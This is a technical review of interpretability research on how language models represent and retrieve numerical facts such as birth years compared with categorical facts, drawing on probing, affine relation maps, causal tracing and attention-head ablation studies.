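Two 2026 papers find similar structure for numbers already in the prompt. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports that models represent the difference between two numbers and the difference between their units in ways that affect which quantity they choose. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* finds a single direction through which a year affects the tense of the text that follows. Swapping along this direction fails with phrases that aren't years, such as "In summary".

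Some directions predict birth years well without affecting the model's answers at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrated this in Llama 2 7B with people born in the twentieth century. They prompted the model with a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They then took two people, a base and a source, and gave the base the source's position along one direction $v$:

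$$\Delta a = (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the last token of the name. If the model uses $v$ for birth years, its prediction should move towards the source's decade. The measure of this shift was the squared distance between the correct digit and the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

| How they found the direction | Mean squared distance from the source's decade |
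|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression, tuned for its effect on the output | 7.1 |
| Training directly on the effect of the swap | 6.4 |

Ordinary regression predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping its direction did no better than leaving the model alone. The cause is the weight that regression gives to each independent direction of variation in the activations. With $n$ people, this weight is

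$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the covariance with birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. If the activations barely vary in some direction, dividing by a tiny variance turns a chance covariance into a large weight. Ridge regression limits this by using a positive $\lambda$.

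Heinzerling and Inui's method is less prone to this problem because it selects directions by covariance, and they tested those directions by editing. Emneby and colleagues also strengthen their case by putting the name before the request for a year in their prompts. But control was only partial. The typical distance fell from about 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge regression. Some of the remaining error probably comes from people whose birth years the model hasn't learned.

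### Compressed scales and digit codes

An ordered direction could space numbers evenly or place larger ones closer together. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for the compression that psychologists report in people, who tend to place small numbers further apart than large ones. They gave six models number-copying prompts and measured the positions of numbers near successive powers of ten. If the spacing were even, each gap would be ten times the one before, whereas logarithmic spacing would make all the gaps equal, giving a ratio of 1.

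AlQuabeh and colleagues found ratios between 0.54 and 1.33 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the numbers' values. These ratios mean the scales were roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. With partial least squares, they found ratios from 1.15 to 14.87, but they argue that this method distorts the spacing because it fits the activations to the numbers themselves.

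Their control experiment weakens the result. In Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, random strings of letters also lined up well by length, with a correlation of 0.89. The apparent number line may therefore partly reflect how long a number is when written out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers weren't well ordered, with a correlation of 0.41.

The evidence on recalled facts is even thinner. Birth years were well ordered in Llama 3.1 8B (0.84) but not in Llama 3.2 1B (0.03). Recent birth years are also a poor test of logarithmic spacing, because on a logarithmic scale the gap between 1600 and 1700 is only 12% larger than the gap between 1800 and 1900. Populations vary much more, but they were too weakly ordered in both models to measure their spacing reliably.

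Other work suggests that models represent how a number is written alongside its size. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between activations for numbers in short sentences. In six models, a logarithmic scale with an extra jump at 10 fitted the distances better than a logarithmic scale alone, at every layer in the main analysis. The jump at 100 was larger. The effect appeared even in Llama 3, which has single tokens for both 9 and 10.

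The strongest evidence for a different format comes from Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 834. If the model represented numbers on a noisy number line, 834 would be the more likely error.

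They then tested whether a model represents each digit as a point on a circle, with 9 next to 0. For a digit $t$, the point is

$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

Predictors trained to find these points recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Predicting the whole number as a point on a single circle worked less than 1% of the time. The two models split numbers into tokens differently, so tokenization alone is unlikely to explain the digit codes.

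Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the circles by moving one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. They did this while Llama 3 8B copied a number, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should make it output 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, and about half of the results were close to it. Edits along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly affect the output, but the edits failed so often that the model may well represent the same number in other ways too, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

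### How a line and a digit code could coexist

A model can use both a number line and a digit code, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions. One direction can represent a number's size while other pairs of directions represent its digits. The two codes may also matter at different points in the computation. Editing the birth-year direction affects the answer when researchers do it at the name, in the early to middle layers, while the digits have to be available at the end of the prompt, where the model writes the answer.

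In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, changing a position along one direction at the name changed which digit the model predicted later, so the two are connected. Something between the name and the output must therefore convert a position on a line into a preference among digits. But they tested only the decade digit, and a line accurate only to within a few decades can't supply the final digit of 1902.

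Later layers might extract a more exact value from several directions together. Alternatively, the name's activation might hold a rough date on the line and the exact digits somewhere else. In the simplest version of the second arrangement, moving Popper along the line would change the century and decade but keep the final 2, giving years such as 1932 and 1952. But Heinzerling and Inui's edits along six directions produced about two dozen other years for Popper, and only three of them (1882, 1932 and 2012) end in 2, about as many as chance would give. One person is a very small sample, though, and an edit strong enough to move a birth year by decades might also disturb the exact digits.

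There is some evidence that larger models rely on more than the line. Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers about other subjects before each question, such as the areas of four other cities before a question about Sapporo's. The examples pulled the model's answer towards the average of the example answers, especially in smaller models. They also shifted the position on the line that a predictor read from the activations. In larger models, this shift was less closely related to the final answer, so these models could often give a number that didn't match that position.

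Levy and Geva studied numbers that were already in the prompt. It is still unknown whether a name's activation contains digit circles for a birth year that the model has to recall.

### Facts about places have an order too

Latitude and longitude are the main problem for the idea that numbers are stored in their own form. The model represents them much as it represents birth years, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 and 0.79 from a small number of directions. So Paris, the answer to a categorical question, also has an ordered position inside the model. The edits suggest that models rely on coordinates less than on years, since longitude was hard to control and editing latitude worked barely better than random edits on comparison questions. Even so, the model represents many properties of a subject in an ordered way, whatever the prompt is about.

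The birth-year direction may not be purely numerical either. It could represent the era in which someone lived, which is also relevant to their nationality, occupation and acquaintances. Heinzerling and Inui measured side effects only on other numerical properties, so their results can't rule this out. A simple test would be to move Popper along the birth-year direction and ask the model where he was born. The direction would look specific to dates if the model kept answering "Vienna" while his birth year changed, and broader if his birthplace changed too.

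A separate representation doesn't imply separate components, because finding the birth-year direction doesn't reveal which attention heads or MLPs wrote it. Linear maps can also recover many categorical answers from a subject's activation, so linearity doesn't distinguish years from categorical facts.

The location of the birth-year direction fits the single-pathway view. In Llama 2 7B, Heinzerling and Inui's edits worked best at the end of the name and the token after it, about 20% to 40% of the way through the layers. Emneby and colleagues got their best results at layer 8 of 32 in the same model. Both results fall where Geva and colleagues place enrichment, so the same MLPs could write both "Vienna" and a position for 1902 into Popper's vector. To show that they don't, an experimenter would have to ablate the components that write the birth-year direction and check that the model can still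 recall birthplaces.

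## The view that mechanisms divide by relation rather than by kind of answer

Language models handle birth years and populations differently, even though both are numbers. For example, birth years were easier to control than populations in Heinzerling and Inui's edits.

The facts differ in ways that could explain this. A birth year belongs to a person, never changes and usually appears near the start of a biography. A town's population changes from census to census, is rounded differently by different writers, and can range from a few dozen to tens of millions. A birth year is closer in stability to a capital than to a population. A model might therefore retrieve each relation in a different way, and whether the answer is a number might matter no more than whether it is a person or a place.

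To turn this into a prediction, let $y_r$ be any measurement of how a model recalls relation $r$, such as the share of answers it loses when an experimenter ablates certain heads. Write

$$y_r = \mu + \delta n_r + u_r$$

where $\mu$ is the average for categorical relations, $n_r$ is 1 for numerical relations and 0 for categorical ones, $\delta$ is the average difference between the two classes, and $u_r$ is whatever is peculiar to the relation. If mechanisms divide by relation, $\delta$ should be small compared with the spread of $u_r$. Comparing birth years with capitals can't test this, because the difference between two relations mixes $\delta$ with two values of $u_r$. The test needs several relations of each class.

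### One affine map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) come closest to providing the data in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, because they applied one measure to 47 relations. They studied how the model gets from its enriched vector for a subject to an answer.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of the name after some early or middle layer, and let $o$ be the final state from which the model reads off its next token. Everything in between is a function $F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the text of the prompt. This function runs through many layers of attention and MLPs, so it could be very complicated. For some relations, though, Hernandez and colleagues found that a matrix and a constant vector come close to reproducing it:

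$$F(s, c) \approx W_r s + b_r$$

The same $W_r$ and $b_r$ serve every subject of the relation. One pair would take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W_r$ from the model instead of training it. The Jacobian of $F$ is the matrix of its derivatives, which record how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Around one subject $s_0$, this gives

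$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + W(s - s_0), \qquad b = F(s_0, c) - W s_0$$

They averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects of the relation. The averaged $W$ underestimated changes in $o$. For capitals, the real change in $o$ between two countries was about four times as large as the predicted one. They therefore multiplied $W$ by a constant, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. It measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model answered correctly. They also ran the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they added

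$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

to his activation, where $o'$ is the final state for Cat Stevens. In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W_r$. If "guitar" became the top answer, the edit counted as a success.

Almost half of the relations exceeded 60% faithfulness in GPT-J. The map also worked about as well on activations from prompts that contained only the subject, which supports the idea that the model enriches its representation of a name before it processes the question. But no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% for companies' chief executives, even though GPT-J could name dozens of them. They conclude that the model decodes some relations nearly linearly and others in a more complicated way, and that it can decode similar-looking facts differently.

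### Presidents' years sit in the middle

Two of the 47 relations have years as answers: when a US president was born and when he was elected. These are their scores in GPT-J beside those of some categorical relations:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Share of edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person's native language | 0.65 | 0.87 |
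| Country's currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| **President's birth year** | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| **President's election year** | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Person's occupation | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Landmark's country | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person's mother | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The model decodes birth years less linearly than capitals but more linearly than landmarks' countries, so the apparent difference between numbers and categories depends on which relations are compared. Among the 24 other relations that Hernandez and colleagues class as factual, ten scored higher than both year relations and fourteen scored lower than both. The average was 0.48 for those 24 and 0.53 for the two year relations, so $\delta$ is about 0.05. The standard deviation among the 24 is 0.25, five times as large. Relations with places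 as answers range from 0.21 to 0.92, so dividing the categorical answers into places and people doesn't explain the spread either.

The relation view predicts this, but two relations are a poor sample of numerical facts, and these two are unusual. The data covers only 19 presidents. Eight are used to estimate the map and 11 to test it, so each test president accounts for about nine percentage points. Presidents also form a well-known sequence, in which birth year is a good predictor of when a president took office. For election years, edits worked best on the embedding of the name's last token, before any layer had processed it. It would be surprising if the same were true of ordinary people's birth years.

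Scoring only the first token makes the year results harder to interpret. In GPT-J, the 15 different birth years in the data have only nine different first tokens, so a match sometimes shows little more than that the model got the century right. Hernandez and colleagues left both year relations out of their LLaMA tests because LLaMA splits years into digits. They also list numerical relations as unexplored, so they evidently didn't regard the questions about presidents as a test of numbers.

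### Predicting decodability from the subject alone

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that much of the variation between relations can be predicted without asking about the relation. So differences between relations in a table like this one need not come from differences in how the model processes them.

They reused the Jacobian calculation but replaced the question with a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for". For an entity $e$, their "entity lens" is

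$$EL(e) = \text{mean}_i\left[J_i(s_e - s_i)\right]$$

where the $s_i$ are the activations of other entities of the same type, here other countries, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian at each of them. The result is a vector that they convert into scores over the whole vocabulary. It gives a rough list of what the model has ready to produce about France in particular. They then checked how high on the list the model's answer to a real question stood. The score for a relation is

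$$A_r = -\text{median}_e \log_{10} \text{rank}(e)$$

so a score of −1 means that the answer typically ranks tenth, and −4 means that it ranks ten-thousandth. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, capitals scored −0.85, or about seventh. Chief executives scored −4.50, or about 32,000th.

Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, meaning that an affine map can recover an answer to the extent that the subject already evokes it. If so, the model might retrieve capitals and chief executives by the same mechanism, and the two might differ only in how prominent they are in the vector for the country or company. Variation between relations would then be poor evidence of separate mechanisms, which would weaken the relation view.

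The evidence for salience is correlational, and its strength varies. The correlation was only 0.43 in GPT-J, the model behind the original results. In Qwen3 8B, changing the wording of the neutral prompt raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.73. The frequency of the answers in OLMo's training documents also correlates with faithfulness, at 0.57. Within a single relation, the lens only weakly predicted which facts the map ranked well, with a median correlation of 0.24, partly because names are ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned words associated with a rabbi called Henry Sobel.

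The 28 relations include presidents' birth years and election years, both of which at first had a faithfulness of 1.000. This was because the tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the map and the model agreed every time by predicting the space. When Rohweder and colleagues put the space in the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. If they had kept the original scores, the overall correlation would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.42. A researcher carelessly comparing years with names could easily have mistaken this artefact for a special mechanism for numbers.

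The corrected scores are again in the middle of the range. Twelve of the 26 other relations are more faithful than both year relations, and fourteen are less faithful than both. But the years don't fit the salience pattern. These are the six relations whose answers ranked lowest in the entity lens:

| Relation | Typical rank of the answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 32,000 | 0.05 |
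| Country's currency | 31,000 | 0.40 |
| **President's birth year** | 28,000 | 0.74 |
| Person's university | 24,000 | 0.59 |
| Company's headquarters | 17,000 | 0.54 |
| Person's mother | 15,000 | 0.07 |

A president's name gives little hint of his birth year, yet an affine map recovers it better than any of the others. Judging from the gaps that Rohweder and colleagues report for other relations, their trend line would put the faithfulness of birth years at about 0.32. The actual figure is 0.42 higher, while the largest such gap they list for a categorical relation is 0.29. Election years are also about 0.29 above the line.

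The numerical label might still explain something beyond salience. This could be because models place birth years along a few ordered directions. A linear map could read a year's position off such a direction even if the year never ranked near the top of the vocabulary under the neutral prompt.

The gap could also have simpler explanations. The first token of 1743 is "174", so the map only has to find the right decade. The score for universities gets similar help, because OLMo's answer for 54 of the 91 people begins with "University". The scores of 0.74 and 0.79 also represent just 14 and 15 presidents out of 19, and those 19 include the presidents whose activations were used to build the map. Testing birth years for several hundred people who aren't presidents, and populations for several hundred towns, would show whether the gap is real and whether it applies to numbers in general or only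 to dates.

### Swapping parts between relations

Rohweder and colleagues also tested directly how much two relations have in common. The affine map is the sum of a constant $b_r$, shared by all subjects, and a term $W_r s$ that depends on the subject. They combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from another and checked which relation's answer came out.

The test used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Turkey. OLMo named both cities correctly for all 22, but the affine map for capitals recovered only 12 capitals. When its subject term was replaced with the one from the largest-city prompt, it still got 11 of those 12 right. In the reverse swap, the map for largest cities kept 8 of its 12 correct answers. The constant alone produced no capitals and no largest cities. So the constant mostly determines whether the map gives the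 capital or the largest city, and the subject term is largely interchangeable between these two relations.

The result depends on how close the relations are. When the subject term came from a prompt about currencies, the map for capitals kept only 6 of its 12 answers and the map for largest cities kept 5. This suggests that close relations share most of the processing that depends on the subject, while distant ones share less.

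The same swap could distinguish between the competing views about numbers. An experimenter could combine the constant for "was born in the year" with the subject term for "was born in the city of", and then with the subject term for "died in the year". If the kind of answer matters, the death-year term should preserve many more birth years than the birthplace term. If relations just vary in how close they are, the birthplace term might do nearly as well, because texts often give a person's place and date of birth together. The test requires affine maps that work reasonably well for all three relations. Rohweder and colleagues couldn't test currencies as a target because the map recovered the currency for only 1 of 10 countries.

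### Linear relations and invented answers

The linearity of a relation is also related to what models do when they don't know a fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters about things that don't exist, with questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?". They counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

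Their measure of linearity differs from faithfulness. They fitted an affine map by ridge regression on three quarters of the real facts for a relation. On the remaining facts, they calculated how much closer the map brought the subject's vector to the answer's vector:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{mean}_j\left[\cos(\hat{o}_j, o_j) - \cos(s_j, o_j)\right]$$

Here $\hat{o}_j$ is the map's prediction. The models invented answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 over 15 relations. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that an affine map turns any subject, even a made-up one, into a plausible answer, so a model that relies on such a map can always produce an answer. Where no such map exists, the model may be more likely to decline. The rates also depend heavily on instructions. When told to answer "I don't know" if unsure, the models almost stopped inventing answers.

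Lu and colleagues extended the analysis to real facts for 28 relations and found that, with refusals excluded, models were more accurate on the more linear relations. Neither this set nor the set of 15 includes numbers. The answers in the set of 15 are people, places, instruments and the like. The set of 28 includes only relations with at least 41 usable facts, which rules out the relations for presidents' years, with 19 facts each.

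Invented people and towns would work well for numerical questions, because the experimenter needs no true answers to score the responses. If OLMo's fairly high faithfulness for birth years holds beyond presidents, models should readily make up a birth year for a person who never existed. They may not make up a population for an invented town as readily. A large gap between birth years and populations would favour the relation view, particularly if the gap between birth years and birthplaces were smaller.

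Even a single relation may be too broad a unit. Lu and colleagues split the relation between products and their makers into cars and software, and fitted a separate map to each. This improved the fit by only 0.018 for cars and 0.009 for software, on a scale where most relations score well above 0.5. For birth years, a similar split might separate people whose dates are famous from people whose dates a model can only estimate from their era.

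### Heads that follow the type of answer

Linear maps summarise many layers at once, so they can't show whether different relations use different components. Some evidence about attention heads comes from prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English", and some heads make one answer or the other more likely.

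Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, sorted such prompts by subject category and answer category, then measured how much each head favoured the false answer over the true one. In GPT-2, they compared groups of 124 prompts each that differed in only one of the two categories. Changing the answer category altered the heads' contributions far more than changing the subject category did.

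The heads were more specialised in the larger Pythia 6.9B. One head in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was almost zero, so researchers who didn't separate the categories would have dismissed it. Another head, in layer 20, strongly favoured true answers for locations and languages but not for organisations. Its weights were also linked to words for places and languages.

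This evidence supports dividing categorical facts by type of answer rather than by relation. "The official language of Australia" and "the native language of Karl Popper" involve different relations and different kinds of subject, but they would probably use similar heads because both answers are languages. By the same logic, birth years, death years and founding dates might share heads because all of them are years. Populations might use the same heads or different ones. The relation view would then be too fine-grained, and the label "numerical" could matter in the same modest way as the label "language".

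These heads may not take part in ordinary recall, though. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, strengthening the heads that had favoured the true answer made the models give it less often. The heads apparently suppress copying in general. How they respond to a contradiction is therefore weak evidence about how a model retrieves a fact when nothing in the prompt competes with it. Campregher and colleagues analysed locations, languages and organisations in Pythia, so years have yet to be tested even in this setting.

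### Places before names

Relations also differ in when a model learns them. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used 160 facts to track OLMo-7B across 40 training snapshots. Seven of their relations form a "location" group, which includes capitals and headquarters but also languages and sports. Three form a "name" group, which consists of book authors, film directors and company chief executives.

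The model reached 80% accuracy on the location group after about 104 billion tokens of training text, but needed about 293 billion for the name group. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of candidates, since far more people than places are prominent in the training data. The right name was often among the model's ten best guesses well before it became the top guess.

At each snapshot, they also traced which heads and MLPs contributed to each answer. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. In the final model, 78 of these helped produce answers for particular relations without being active for subjects or for text in general. This seems to support relation-specific machinery, although one head can serve several relations under this definition. Another 99 heads were active only for individual facts, but this group was very unstable, with an overlap of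 only 0.2 out of 1 between its members in the last snapshot and those in the final model.

Hakimi and colleagues found only marginal differences between the heads used for the two groups of relations and merged the groups for most of their analysis. In the middle layers, however, the name relations involved more heads, and those heads changed roles more often. A model can therefore need nearly three times as much text to learn one kind of fact as another and still retrieve both with largely the same components.

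None of the ten relations has a numerical answer, but the snapshots are public, so adding birth years and populations would be straightforward. If models learned birth years late in training, that alone would not suggest a separate mechanism. It would be more useful to know whether the heads active for birth years and populations overlap more with each other than either set does with the heads for capitals.

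## Are numerical facts spread over more components?

A model could retrieve years and names with overlapping sets of heads and MLPs but depend on more of them for years. One reason to expect this is that a model may get Popper's era from a position on a line and the exact digits of 1902 from somewhere else, in which case more components may have to contribute to "1902" than to "Paris". Testing this requires measuring how much of the effect on a task is concentrated in a few components. The task must involve recall, so measurements from tasks such as comparing two years in the prompt are unsuitable.

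### Measuring concentration

Suppose an experimenter patches each of $n$ components in turn and records its effect on the answer, $x_i$. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

It is 0 if all components have the same effect and $(n-1)/n$ if one component has the entire effect. A simpler measure is the smallest number of components whose effects add up to a set share of the total, such as 80%.

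The table applies both to invented effects for five attention heads.

| | Capitals | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the five heads | 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Heads needed for 80% of the effect | 1 | 4 |
| Heads needed for 95% of the effect | 4 | 5 |

For capitals, the first head differs from each of the other four by 0.75, and those four are equal. The formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 6. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 1 gives 0.6. For birth years, the differences add up to 2, and the same division gives 0.2.

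At the 80% threshold, retrieving birth years appears to require four times as many heads as retrieving capitals. At 95%, the two counts look almost the same, because the count for capitals now includes three heads that hardly matter. Reporting only one threshold can therefore obscure a real difference.

To get an ablation count, the experimenter removes components one after another, without putting any back, and counts how many are gone when the model has lost a set share of its performance. The count can disagree with the other measures when components duplicate each other. Suppose two heads each supply "Paris" and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have an effect of zero and the Gini coefficient is undefined. Removing both makes the model lose the answer, so the ablation count is two.

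### Concentration over layers

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* applies causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 prompts that each model completed correctly. The researchers added noise to the input, then restored either attention or the MLPs at one layer to see how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They used Gini coefficients to measure how unevenly the recovery was spread over layers at the subject's last token.

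In the GPT and LLaMA models, the largest effects were mostly in early MLPs. Qwen models, including those that DeepSeek had trained further, also had large effects in early attention. The Gini coefficients showed that these attention effects were concentrated in particular layers. In most GPT and LLaMA models except GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, both attention and MLP effects were spread more evenly across layers.

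The model did not always need a layer that had a large share of the effect. In a second experiment, the researchers restored the subject's state but kept the noisy activation in the attention or MLP block where the effect was most concentrated. This should remove most of the recovery if the information has to pass through that block.

| Model | Recovery lost by blocking the top attention layer | Recovery lost by blocking the top MLP layer |
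|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, all four models appear to depend on MLPs, including the two that had seemed to rely on early attention. The researchers think the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked.

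They therefore zeroed the output of five consecutive layers at once and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens still related to the subject. In Qwen, zeroing early attention now caused a large drop in this count. However, the count measures how much the model has retrieved about the subject in general, not whether it can give a particular answer. The results varied within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, unlike LLaMA-3.1-8B, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

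The evidence that Qwen concentrates recall in early attention is mixed and depends on the intervention. The restoration experiments also use noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate peaks. All the prompts come from CounterFact, whose published examples have names and labels as answers, so the Gini coefficients provide little evidence about recall of years.

### Fifty ablations in one model, one in another

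Models differ far more when researchers count ablations. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on a set of 493 facts. For each model, he removed attention heads in order of importance until accuracy had fallen by 80%, first on the facts that the model knew and then on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

| Model | Attention heads | Ablations, model's own facts | Ablations, shared facts |
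|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking recall of shared facts took 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and one in the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B is less certain because the paper's text also gives a figure of eight.

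Venkatesh attributes the contrast to the models' different attention designs. In Pythia, every head has its own keys, which help determine which tokens it attends to, and its own values, which determine what information it moves from those tokens. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables six heads.

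So "one ablation" means something different in each family. If we count every disabled head, the comparison is 50 heads to six, which is still a big difference but much smaller than 50 to one. The models were also tested on different facts. The shared set had 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen, and Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions.

The largest counts are also hard to interpret as circuit sizes. In Pythia-160M, reaching 80% damage required removing 135 of the model's 144 heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows why such counts need a random baseline. It compares how removing selected heads and removing random ones affect the ability to continue repeated text. In GPT-Neo, an older open model, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of the benefit the model got from repetition. If removing 50 random heads did similar damage in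 Pythia-1.4B, the count of 50 would be weak evidence about factual recall.

Grouped-query attention can't fully explain where models concentrate recall either. LLaMA 3 models also use it, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* mostly places their recall in early MLPs. Venkatesh didn't test LLaMA, so LLaMA's ablation count could still be low. He acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Isolating the effect of attention would require two models that differ only in their attention.

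### Does removing a layer-0 head break recall or the whole model?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical heads are in layer 0, the first layer. Removing one set of keys and values there reduced the smaller model's factual accuracy by 97.2%, to 1.7%. Everything later in the model builds on the output of layer 0, so the removal could have damaged much more than factual recall. The result would be strong evidence of a recall bottleneck if the model could still do other things.

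Venkatesh's own results suggest that it is. He also tested the models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a mango to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model can find by tracking the names in the prompt, without recalling any facts about the world. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 of layer 0 was the most important head for both this task and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two tasks had different top heads, but both heads were in layer 0 and shared the same keys and values.

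His controls don't show that layer 0 is specialised for facts. Removing heads from other layers did no such damage, which means only that layer 0 is unusual. Testing whether the model could still predict ordinary text would be more informative. One result does suggest a more specific effect than general collapse. Without its top head, Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured the wrong name by a clear margin, whereas a completely broken model might have no preference. But the wrong name appears twice in the prompt, so even a badly damaged model might favour it.

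Other models have early heads whose removal harms many abilities at once. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these universal heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single head from layer 1 cut the score on a school mathematics test from 78.5 to 1.2 and on a programming test from 58.4 to zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the score fell from 68.0 to 23.2, which is about chance level. Someone who tested only factual questions might have concluded that this head was a bottleneck for knowledge.

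Some early heads are less general. Removing one head from layer 0 of the same model reduced its score on another programming test to zero but lowered its MMLU score by only 4.4 points. The Qwen heads are probably universal, since they are important for both facts and name-tracking, but this would need to be tested.

Patching gave a different result for name-tracking in almost the same model. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) searched 364 heads and MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for small circuits on five name-tracking prompts. Only one head, in layer 25 of 28, was in all five circuits. A second head, in layer 19, was in four, and the other 16 components were each in at most three.

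These results are compatible with the layer-0 ablations. If a layer-0 head helps the model process any text, ablating it would severely impair recall, but patching it could have almost no effect because the head does the same thing for both prompts. So the single ablation that breaks recall in Qwen is poor evidence that factual recall itself is concentrated in one place.

### Answer range and scattered signals

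Within one model, relations could differ in concentration because some have many more possible answers than others. The most relevant evidence comes from Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to identify which of 16 relations a passage expressed, using the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model produced the answer. Each probe learned from five examples per relation.

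They compared the probe's precision on each relation with its answer range, which they measured as the number of distinct answers in Wikidata. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that were correct. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation of a star | 88 | 98.8% |
| Singer's voice type | 96 | 94.2% |
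| Military or police rank | 1,908 | 77.2% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76.2% |
| What a bridge crosses | 15,572 | 87.9% |
| Member of | 79,764 | 68.8% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 43.9% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 40.1% |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 65.9% |

Relations with more possible answers were generally harder to identify, but the probe identified "follows", which has the most answers, much better than "mother" and "spouse". Precision may be low for those two because the probe also had to distinguish them from "child", and passages about families often mention several relatives.

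For each head, Popovič and Färber also calculated how much it contributed to the probe's decision:

$$\text{HeadScore}_h = \sum_{m \in h} \Delta W_m x_m$$

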